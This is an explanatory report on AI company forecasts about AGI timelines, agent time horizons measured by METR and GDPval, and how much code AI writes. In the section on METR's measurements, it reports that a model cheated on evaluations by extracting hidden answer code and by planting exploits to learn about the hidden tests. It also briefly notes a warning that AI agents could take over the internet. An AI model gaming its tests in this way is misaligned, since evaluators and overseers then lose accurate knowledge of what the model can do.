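# What researchers at leading AI companies forecast for the next one to five years

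## What company researchers are forecasting, and how to read a forecast date

Leaders and researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems have said what they expect AI to be able to do over the next one to five years, and many have given dates. These companies include Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, xAI, Microsoft and the main Chinese developers. The forecasts appear in essays, interviews, policy submissions and company announcements. They range from how long a job an AI system will be able to finish alone to the year AI will match people at most cognitive work or begin to design its own successors.

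A forecast date given without explanation is ambiguous. "2027" may be a company's target, the earliest year the speaker thinks possible, or the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. Speakers may also mean different things by the event they are predicting.

### Who is speaking, and what they can see

In this report, "company researchers" are people, including chief executives, who worked for one of these firms when they made the forecast. Anyone who has left counts as an outsider in later forecasts, even if they still have inside knowledge. A forecast represents the company's position when the company publishes it in its own name, so a date that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, guesses at on stage is his own forecast rather than OpenAI's.

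Insiders' forecasts deserve attention because insiders work with models before release and have data that outsiders lack. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models drafted and its four authors checked, points out that the companies own the best data on how far AI already does AI research, such as productivity figures and logs of code changes. Insiders also know what their company has agreed to buy. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times) lists the computing contracts in the prospectus: at least $110 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI over terms running into 2029,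 at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. The people who negotiated these contracts could estimate Anthropic's computing power for 2027 before outside analysts could.

According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Access to private data therefore makes an insider's forecast worth considering, but it is a poor reason to treat any one insider's date as settled.

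### What is supposed to arrive

The usual end point of these forecasts is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Companies define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by Caporal in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system better than top experts in most fields that can work alone for long periods, in many copies at once. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, adds a cost limit. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, its standard is an AI that beats a top-tenth professional at non-physical work for no more than five times what the person costs. The institute's panel gave a median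 date of 2050.

Suppose one researcher says 2027 and means the OpenAI charter's threshold, while another says 2030 and means the institute's. The charter's threshold, outperforming ordinary workers at most paid tasks, is easier to meet than the institute's, which is outperforming the best tenth of professionals at a tolerable price. If the harder threshold takes three more years to meet, both forecasts can be right. Differences in definition can shift a forecast by much more than three years. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

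Some forecasts give a date for AGI without defining it. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his annual survey of the field in October 2026 with the prediction "AGI 2027", and Lee reasonably asks how anyone will grade it a year later. A month before Benaich's prediction, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI was already here.

Speakers also differ on which stage they are forecasting. A capability can exist inside a company before anyone else can use it, then go into products, and only later affect wages or output. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* reported Altman's remark that OpenAI might have an AGI-level system by the end of 2026. He was referring to an internal system, so his forecast could come true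 without the public noticing.

Two other end points concern AI research itself. An automated AI researcher is a system that carries out AI research projects on its own, though people might still choose the projects. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, with little or no human work. People use this second term loosely. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* applies it to Anthropic's reliance on its own technology to produce future models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reserves "full recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding and the successor does the same. According to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), he believes this does not exist yet but could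 soon. Someone can therefore say without contradiction that recursive self-improvement has begun but full recursive self-improvement has not.

### The forms a date can take

OpenAI has set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target shows where the company means to put its staff and computing power, but it cannot be read as a probability, because people sometimes set targets they think they will probably miss.

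An "as early as" forecast gives the earliest date for an event but no latest date. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". That statement would still be true if 2026 ended without powerful AI. Five months later Anthropic told the US government that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Sarma and colleagues quote both statements. The second is much stronger because it would be false if powerful AI did not emerge in that period.

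Some forecasts give a date but are so vague that it is hard to name an outcome that would prove them wrong. For example, at an Amazon conference in December 2026, Altman predicted that people's expectations of AI would be completely different by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*.

More careful forecasts give the most likely year, the median (the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened) or the probability that it happens by a stated date. Readers often confuse the first two. The numbers below are invented, for a forecaster who thinks AGI could arrive in any of several coming years.

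| Year of arrival (invented example) | Chance of arrival then | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 12% | 55% |
| 2030 | 9% | 64% |
| 2031 | 7% | 71% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 13% | 84% |
| After 2035, or never | 16% | |

Her most likely year is 2027, the only year to which she gives as much as a 20% chance. Her median is 2029, the year in which the running total first passes 50%. The median is later because AGI could arrive long after 2027 but only a little before it, and those later dates push back the median without changing the most likely year. She could honestly tell one interviewer "as early as 2026", another "most likely 2027" and a third "even odds by 2029". She also thinks there is a 72% chance that 2027 will end without AGI, which readers would not learn from the headline "Expert says 2027".

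If 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI and she learns nothing else, she removes the first two rows and divides each remaining probability by 72%. The chance becomes 21% for 2028, 17% for 2029 and 12.5% for 2030, which together make 50% by the end of 2030. Her median has moved a year later and her most likely year is now 2028, though she has not changed her mind about how AI works. Some of the delay in published forecasts is harmless in this way. If a forecast moves later much faster than this arithmetic explains, that would suggest the original probabilities were wrong.

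*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI but was an outsider by then. In November 2025 the group added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Sarma and colleagues describe Kokotajlo as having since moved from about 2027 to about 2030. If 2027 was his most likely year and 2030 is his median, part of that difference comes from comparing two different statistics.

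The clearest forecasts give the probability that something will happen by a certain date, but even these are hard to grade. An event with a 28% chance usually won't happen, so one miss shows very little. A weather forecaster makes thousands of forecasts, so we can check whether it rained on about 28% of the days given a 28% chance of rain. AGI would arrive only once, and nobody has a track record of predicting it.

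### Dates that depend on something else

Nearly all of these forecasts are conditional. Most assume that investment continues and that no war, credit crisis or new law interferes. An increasingly important condition is that the companies do not deliberately slow down.

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In November he proposed a law that would make a company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help develop the next ones, except for safety work. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its own next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Over four generations of models, a 90-day wait would add at most about a year, since people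 and older models could keep working in the meantime. A forecast could be off by that much even if its reasoning about the technology was sound.

When a forecast assumes a condition, one can calculate how much that condition changes the number. Suppose the invented forecaster's 28% by the end of 2027 assumes no deliberate slowdown. She thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown, in which case her forecast would be only 12%. Her overall figure is 0.75 × 28% + 0.25 × 12%, or 24%. Two people who agree on the 28% can still publish different dates if only one of them expects governments to intervene.

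Conditions can let a forecaster avoid admitting she was wrong. If her forecast assumes that the companies won't slow down, and they do slow down and AGI doesn't come, the forecast is void. She should therefore state beforehand how much of a slowdown would void it. A six-week delay at one company probably wouldn't void a forecast for a date five years away, but it could void one for next spring.

### What the speakers stand to gain

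Many academics regard the early dates as salesmanship. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told the news agency AFP that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off" (Barfield 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). The sums have since grown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and sees recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan. Such a company needs investors who believe that very valuable systems are near. The spending is therefore not independent evidence for the dates, because the biggest spenders are often the firms with the boldest timelines, as Sarma and colleagues observe.

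Recruitment probably also gives companies a reason to forecast early dates. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He doesn't mention dates there, but a pitch that dangerous systems are close and the company is careful would be much less persuasive if those systems were thirty years away.

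It is harder to judge how companies' interests in regulation affect their forecasts. Kersting thinks the warnings amount to a claim that the technology is so dangerous that only the speaker can be trusted with it. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's calls for rules have brought accusations of "regulatory capture", the shaping of rules to suit the firms they bind. His November proposal would apply only to companies at the frontier, so it doesn't fit well with the crudest version of the charge, that big companies want rules to crush small rivals. It might still hold back his closest competitors. A company that wants no new rules has a reason to give later dates, or none.

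Legal risk also gives companies a reason to avoid bold forecast dates. Companies that sell shares must disclose what could go wrong, and Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the filing's 69,800 words on risk with 15,600 in Meta's. A long list of dangers protects a company from investors who might later sue, whereas a promised date would give them grounds to sue. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes that warning alongside the filing's statement that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which gives no date. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger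 to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic has a motive to sound alarming in one document and calm in another.

Some of the bias may be honest. A person who expects a catastrophe may lean towards early dates because a late warning is useless. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told AFP that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join these companies. Their forecasts would then be sincere but still lean early as a group. Employees don't all lean the same way, however. Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI.

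It is also hard to say what investors reward. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his second essay and announced the delay, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. One morning's trading proves little, but the rise doesn't fit well with the idea that investors reward only speed.

Even if all the suspicions are justified, they are not a reason to lower an estimate below what it was before hearing the forecast. Suppose a listener gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and then hears an executive predict it. If the executive would make that prediction nine times in ten when it was true and six times in ten when it was false, the listener's estimate should rise to 39% (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42)). If he would make it nine times in ten either way, the prediction provides no information and the estimate should stay at 30%. To go below 30%,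 the listener needs evidence about the systems themselves or a flaw in the argument for the date.

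## How long AI agents will be able to work alone

Independent evaluators measure how long a job AI systems can finish without help. Their published results provide evidence relevant to forecasts of this ability. They test agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

In a personal essay from September 2025, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser, then a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour workdays by the middle of 2026. He also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

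Schrittwieser got these dates by extending the lines on two charts, one from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. He compared people who thought AI had stalled to people who dismissed Covid in early 2020, when case numbers were small but doubling fast. He gave no probabilities and said little about what could make the forecast wrong, except that a sudden stop to such a long trend would be very surprising. The forecast therefore depends on both charts being reliable and their trends continuing.

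### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. An agent might need only 40 minutes for a task that takes a person 12 hours, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for 12 hours.

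METR first has people with the relevant expertise do the tasks and times them. The tasks, over a hundred of them, all involve software, and they range from jobs of a few seconds to jobs of many hours. METR then runs each model on every task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and records how often it succeeds. Models nearly always succeed at the short tasks and mostly fail at the long ones. The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to these results. One way of writing it is:

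P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the task length at which that chance is one half (the 50% horizon), and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon.

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% cut the task length by a factor of almost 11.

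To forecast, one assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is today's horizon, t is now the number of months ahead, and d is the doubling time in months. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months across six years of models. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extended that trend and concluded that agents would carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade. Growth has been faster since 2024. By Anthropic's figures, the Claude models went from tasks of an hour and a half in early 2025 to tasks of 12 hours in early 2026. That eightfold rise is three doublings in a year, or one every four months.

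### Did agents reach a full working day by mid-2026?

When Schrittwieser wrote, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. At the long-run trend of doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached about six hours by June 2026, so his forecast of eight hours required slightly faster growth.

The actual growth was much faster. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours. In March it corrected its curve-fitting, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and the one for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. That was still one and a half times the working day Schrittwieser had predicted, and it came about four months before his deadline, so his prediction was right at 50% reliability. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) noted that METR's next leading result, for Anthropic's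 Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours.

The forecast was slightly off at the 80% success rate. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reads METR's 80% chart as giving Mythos Preview a horizon of about four hours (Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*). The model's horizon at a 50% success rate is 16 hours, so METR's curve implies that it would finish an eight-hour task about two times in three.

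Schrittwieser did not state a success rate. The METR chart he extended uses 50%, so he deserves credit for his forecast by that standard. But few people would say that an employee who fails at half of their day-long tasks can work a full day alone, so a reader who didn't know the chart would have expected more than he was forecasting. At an 80% success rate, the models were probably only a few months late. Naam's November comparison includes an estimate, based on other benchmark scores, that OpenAI's models would have an 80% horizon of just under nine hours on METR's scale.

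One can also read the prediction literally, as a claim about how long an agent keeps working. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, left Claude Opus 4.7 to build a software package on its own. According to One Useful Thing's *the twilight of the chatbots*, the model worked for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and produced what would have taken human engineers between two and 17 weeks. Both the model's running time and the estimated human time are well over a working day. But this was one project, and a single success doesn't show how often agents succeed. The wide range also shows how uncertain estimates of human time are when nobody has done the task by hand.

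### How far METR's numbers can bear weight

The same uncertainty affects METR's longest tasks. Cotra, who had recently joined METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR has more often guessed how long the very long ones take humans. Opus 4.6 solved so much of the suite that few tasks remained to show where it would start to fail. METR's 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is less than a working day, so the February result alone did not settle whether Schrittwieser's prediction was right, though the Mythos Preview result gave it much stronger support.

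Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR telling people to take the warnings about noise literally. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the speed-up of the preceding months was real or a statistical accident. Shashwat Goel had made a related complaint about the earlier suite in *How to game the METR plot*. Only 14 tasks then fell between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were competing. Because METR assumes a logistic curve, he argued, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. This applies more to the jump from one model to the next than to the whole series, since a handful of tasks can't explain a rise from the 30 seconds Lee gives for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours.

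Cheating has made the most recent measurements harder still. In June 2026 METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the time-horizon suite and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to score its work. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on whether cheating runs were counted as failures, counted as successes or excluded, and on how many cheating attempts it detected. Cheating on long tasks affects the estimate most because the suite has so few of them.

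METR has since turned to other tests. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks over ten business days, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a tight budget. In November, METR published its first broad update since the spring, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Progress is still exponential on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider one of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.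 Even so, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

Critics had long said that the original suite left this kind of work out. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real jobs. A program marks the answers, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources rarely run short, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because models that could do four minutes of programming in 2023 can now do a day of it, and an employer of programmers would want to know that. His criticism is much stronger against people who take a 16-hour horizon to mean that AI can do everything a person does in two days.

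The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a simpler objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, when commentators worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph. The model had done so only at 50% success. He pointed out that the graph still had plenty of room at 80%, and more at 95%, for which METR publishes no figure. METR's task suite is too small to support a 95% figure for long tasks, because it would take dozens of day-long tasks to tell a model that fails one time in 20 from one that fails one time in ten.

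### Matching experts in many industries

Schrittwieser's prediction about human experts relied on GDPval, a test OpenAI released in the same month as his essay. OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work. They produced 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Another expert in the same occupation compares the model's work with a human's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

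In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 48% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for its GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Because ties count in the model's favour, equal performance would give a score somewhat above 50%, but 71% is probably higher than that score. On this test the prediction came true about a year early, and within three months of when he made it.

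GDPval gives the model complete instructions and the files it needs to produce one piece of work, so it doesn't test whether the model can work out what needs doing. The model can't call the client, discover that the request makes no sense, or spend a month improving a draft in response to criticism. GDPval also compares only the finished work, which may not reflect a professional's wider judgment. For example, a lawyer might write a worse brief than the model but know that the case should have been settled.

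In *how close is ai to taking my job* (February 2026), a writer at Epoch AI tried the models on his own work and was much less impressed than GDPval's judges. The article the AI wrote had so many problems that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. It even failed to move a finished article onto two websites, because it mishandled the footnotes. He gave a 5% chance that an AI would be able to write an article to his standard by the end of 2026, and even odds by late 2028 or early 2029. His test covers only one person's job, but he judged the work by whether he would use it, which is closer to what people usually mean by matching an expert.

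So Schrittwieser was right about the test he was extrapolating from. Whether he was right about "many industries" depends on how much of an expert's job one thinks the test captures, and he didn't say. His prediction that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027 is vague in the same way. It already looks true on GDPval. METR's judgement tasks are a harder test, but if models still do worse than people on them in December 2027, he could reasonably answer that "many tasks" never meant all tasks.

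### From days to weeks by the end of 2027

In June 2026 Anthropic published a forecast in its own name that went further than its former forecaster's. *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that, if the trend holds, tasks that take a skilled person days "could come into range this year", and that in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take weeks. It describes the trend as the length of task that models "can reliably complete", although the 12 hours it gives for Opus 4.6 is METR's figure for 50% success.

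The forecast from METR's growth formula depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. December 2027 is 21 months after March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double 5.25 times in that period, from 16 hours to 16 × 2^5.25, or about 609 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it will double three times, to 128 hours. The table also gives results for the 80% horizon and assumes a 40-hour week.

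| Horizon in March 2026 | December 2027, doubling every four months | December 2027, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 609 hours (15 weeks) | 128 hours (3 weeks) |
| 4 hours, at 80% success | 152 hours (almost 4 weeks) | 32 hours (4 days) |

Anthropic's forecast looks likely to come true at a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's. Even if the length of tasks that AI agents can complete went back to doubling every seven months, it would reach two weeks in the summer of 2027. At an 80% success rate, the forecast would come true only if growth continued at close to the recent, faster pace. Anthropic wrote "could" and "if this trend holds", so it didn't firmly predict either outcome.

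The four-month pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Companies could raise spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it takes up a large share of their computing power, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power, so the essay predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027.

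Growth may already have begun to slow. Naam's article reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based it on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores. Starting from 16 hours in March, the formula gives 64 hours for November if the horizon doubles every four months and 35 hours if it doubles every seven, so Todd's figure fits the slower rate if it refers to 50% success. But an estimate that converts one benchmark's scores into another's could easily be out by a factor of two, enough to account for the difference between the two projections. The 16 hours was also a minimum, so if Mythos Preview's true horizon was higher, growth since then has been slower still.

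In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, when Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, she thought she had been much too cautious. Todd's estimate falls between 24 and 40 hours. Her January forecast may turn out to have been a little low but reasonable, and her March reassessment an overreaction to one noisy result.

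### What happens on real work

The tasks in METR's tests and GDPval were prepared in advance, which is a weakness of both. Two companies have now published how often agents finish the work their own researchers give them, and in November 2026 Naam used this data to argue against extrapolating from benchmarks at all.

Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for ambiguous or impossible requests from researchers and for faults in the agent's tools. Estimates on METR's scale, based on the models' other benchmark scores, are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, was off by more than a hundredfold. Naam thinks these gaps arise because benchmarks need tasks that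 a machine can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than real ones.

OpenAI's own account supports his point about messiness. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length, so a single time horizon averages over large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

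These numbers seem to conflict with OpenAI's GDPval scores. Judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a professional's on 83% of tasks that take about seven hours, yet half a year later OpenAI's researchers were getting AI agents to complete four-to-eight-hour tasks about a third of the time. Both can be true because GDPval measures whether the work is as good as another person's, which may itself be poor, while a researcher needs the result to work.

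Naam himself supplies part of the best reply. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and someone who already knows the field could be up to ten times faster. If the people at OpenAI and Google estimated how long the work would take an experienced colleague, that difference could account for up to a tenfold gap. Dividing 33 and 41 by ten leaves the benchmarks three or four times too high, which is about two doublings, or eight months if task length doubles every four months. Even the full factor of 33 is only five doublings. If the gap between benchmarks and real work stays the same size, the forecasts are right about what agents will do but place it 20 months too early at that pace, or nearly three years too early if each doubling takes seven months.

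The more serious part of Naam's case is his claim that the gap is growing. In September, he read OpenAI's figures, which then ran only to July, as showing almost no progress on real research. OpenAI's November figures, which use a revised method, show quite a lot. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at that level of success more than doubled in seven months, faster than METR's original trend.

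Naam answers that at 80% success OpenAI's horizon has grown far more slowly than the forecasts require. The same figures suggest he is right about that too. METR's curve can be fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with the tasks placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the logarithmic midpoints of the two ranges. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But they show agents improving quickly at long tasks they used to fail and slowly at short tasks they should never fail, which probably explains why the two sides disagree about the same company.

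Two things other than the agents' ability could explain the slow part. If one request in ten is too vague for anyone to carry out, no improvement in the model will raise the success rate above 90%, and the 80% horizon will look short however good the agent is. Researchers probably also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, so that a two-hour task in October was harder than a two-hour task in March. Naam's adjustment accounts for the vague requests but not for the harder work. Agents with a short horizon can still be useful. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's November study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, mainly through agents that assist people.

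A forecast about agents working alone assumes that nobody is there to catch their failures, so Naam has the better data for it and the more relevant success rate. If OpenAI's figures keep growing as they did from March to October, by December 2027 its agents will finish research tasks of about 15 hours half the time, and tasks of less than half an hour 80% of the time. The weeks-long work that Anthropic forecasts would then be possible on METR's tasks but not in OpenAI's own research.

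## How much code and office work AI will take over

A programmer can let AI write almost every line of a program and still decide what to build and check that it works. AI could therefore write most code well before anyone can trust agents to work alone. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted what share of code AI would write, and in May he predicted how many office workers it could put out of work.

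### Ninety per cent of the code

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said on 10 March 2025 of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". That put the 90% forecast between June and September 2025, and the forecast for essentially all code in March 2026.

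He gave no probability for either date, but he added that a programmer would still have to specify what the program is for, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to other people's and judge whether the design was secure. As long as people had to do these things, he expected AI to make programmers more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over these tasks too, first in programming and then in every industry: "all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems".

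By September 2025, the forecast had not come true for the industry as a whole. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (small units of code) and ran it on more than 30 million code changes by 170,000 developers. In the November 2025 version of their paper, *Who is using AI to code?*, they estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States.

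The leading companies came much closer to Amodei's forecast, but later than he predicted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google reported in October 2024 that AI wrote over a quarter of its code, and has since reported half and then three quarters. Both companies sell coding models, so they have a reason to publish a high number. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, found a similar level at a mid-sized software company that gave its engineers AI coding tools without spending limits. By April 2026, seven months after Amodei's later deadline, the company was labelling about 90% of its code changes as AI-authored.

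Amodei thinks he was right. At a Salesforce conference in October 2025, he said the 90% forecast had already come true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Anthropic's own figure for seven months later, "more than 80%", doesn't fit that claim well unless he was counting differently or thinking of particular teams. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". An error of a year or two is small in a forecast about the decade but very large in one with a deadline of three to six months.

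### What "written by AI" counts

These percentages measure different things. Daniotti and colleagues counted functions, Anthropic counts merged code (code added to the company's main programs), and He and colleagues counted pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it is merged. If AI drafts a pull request and an engineer rewrites a third of it, the whole pull request may still be labeled AI-authored. Google's 2024 figure covered only AI-generated code that engineers had reviewed and accepted.

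*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) searched the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, for traces that AI tools leave. By the end of the period it covered, 17% of pull requests contained such traces. The true share must be higher, because a programmer who pastes in code from a chatbot may leave no trace.

AI can also write a high share of code without people writing any less. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand, then starts using an agent that adds 900 more. AI now writes 90% of her code, though she types as much as before. Something like this seems to have happened on a large scale. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that developers who had adopted every kind of AI coding tool produced about 17 times as many lines as before. If they still typed as much as before,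 AI would have written 94% of the total.

The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much of a programmer's job it has taken over. Anthropic reports that AI writes more than 80% of its code, but by its own count for August 2026, Claude "leads" only 26% of its research and development work.

### Why output rises less than code

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, which hosts most open-source software. Records from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, helped them see when each developer first used each kind of AI tool. They matched every adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The one-year gap matters because a developer who seemed not to be using AI in the adopter's own week might have been using it privately.

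The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task on their own. The table shows the combined effect of all three at each stage from writing code to releasing a product.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Amount after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
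| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

A developer who writes 17 times as much code releases 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those steps.

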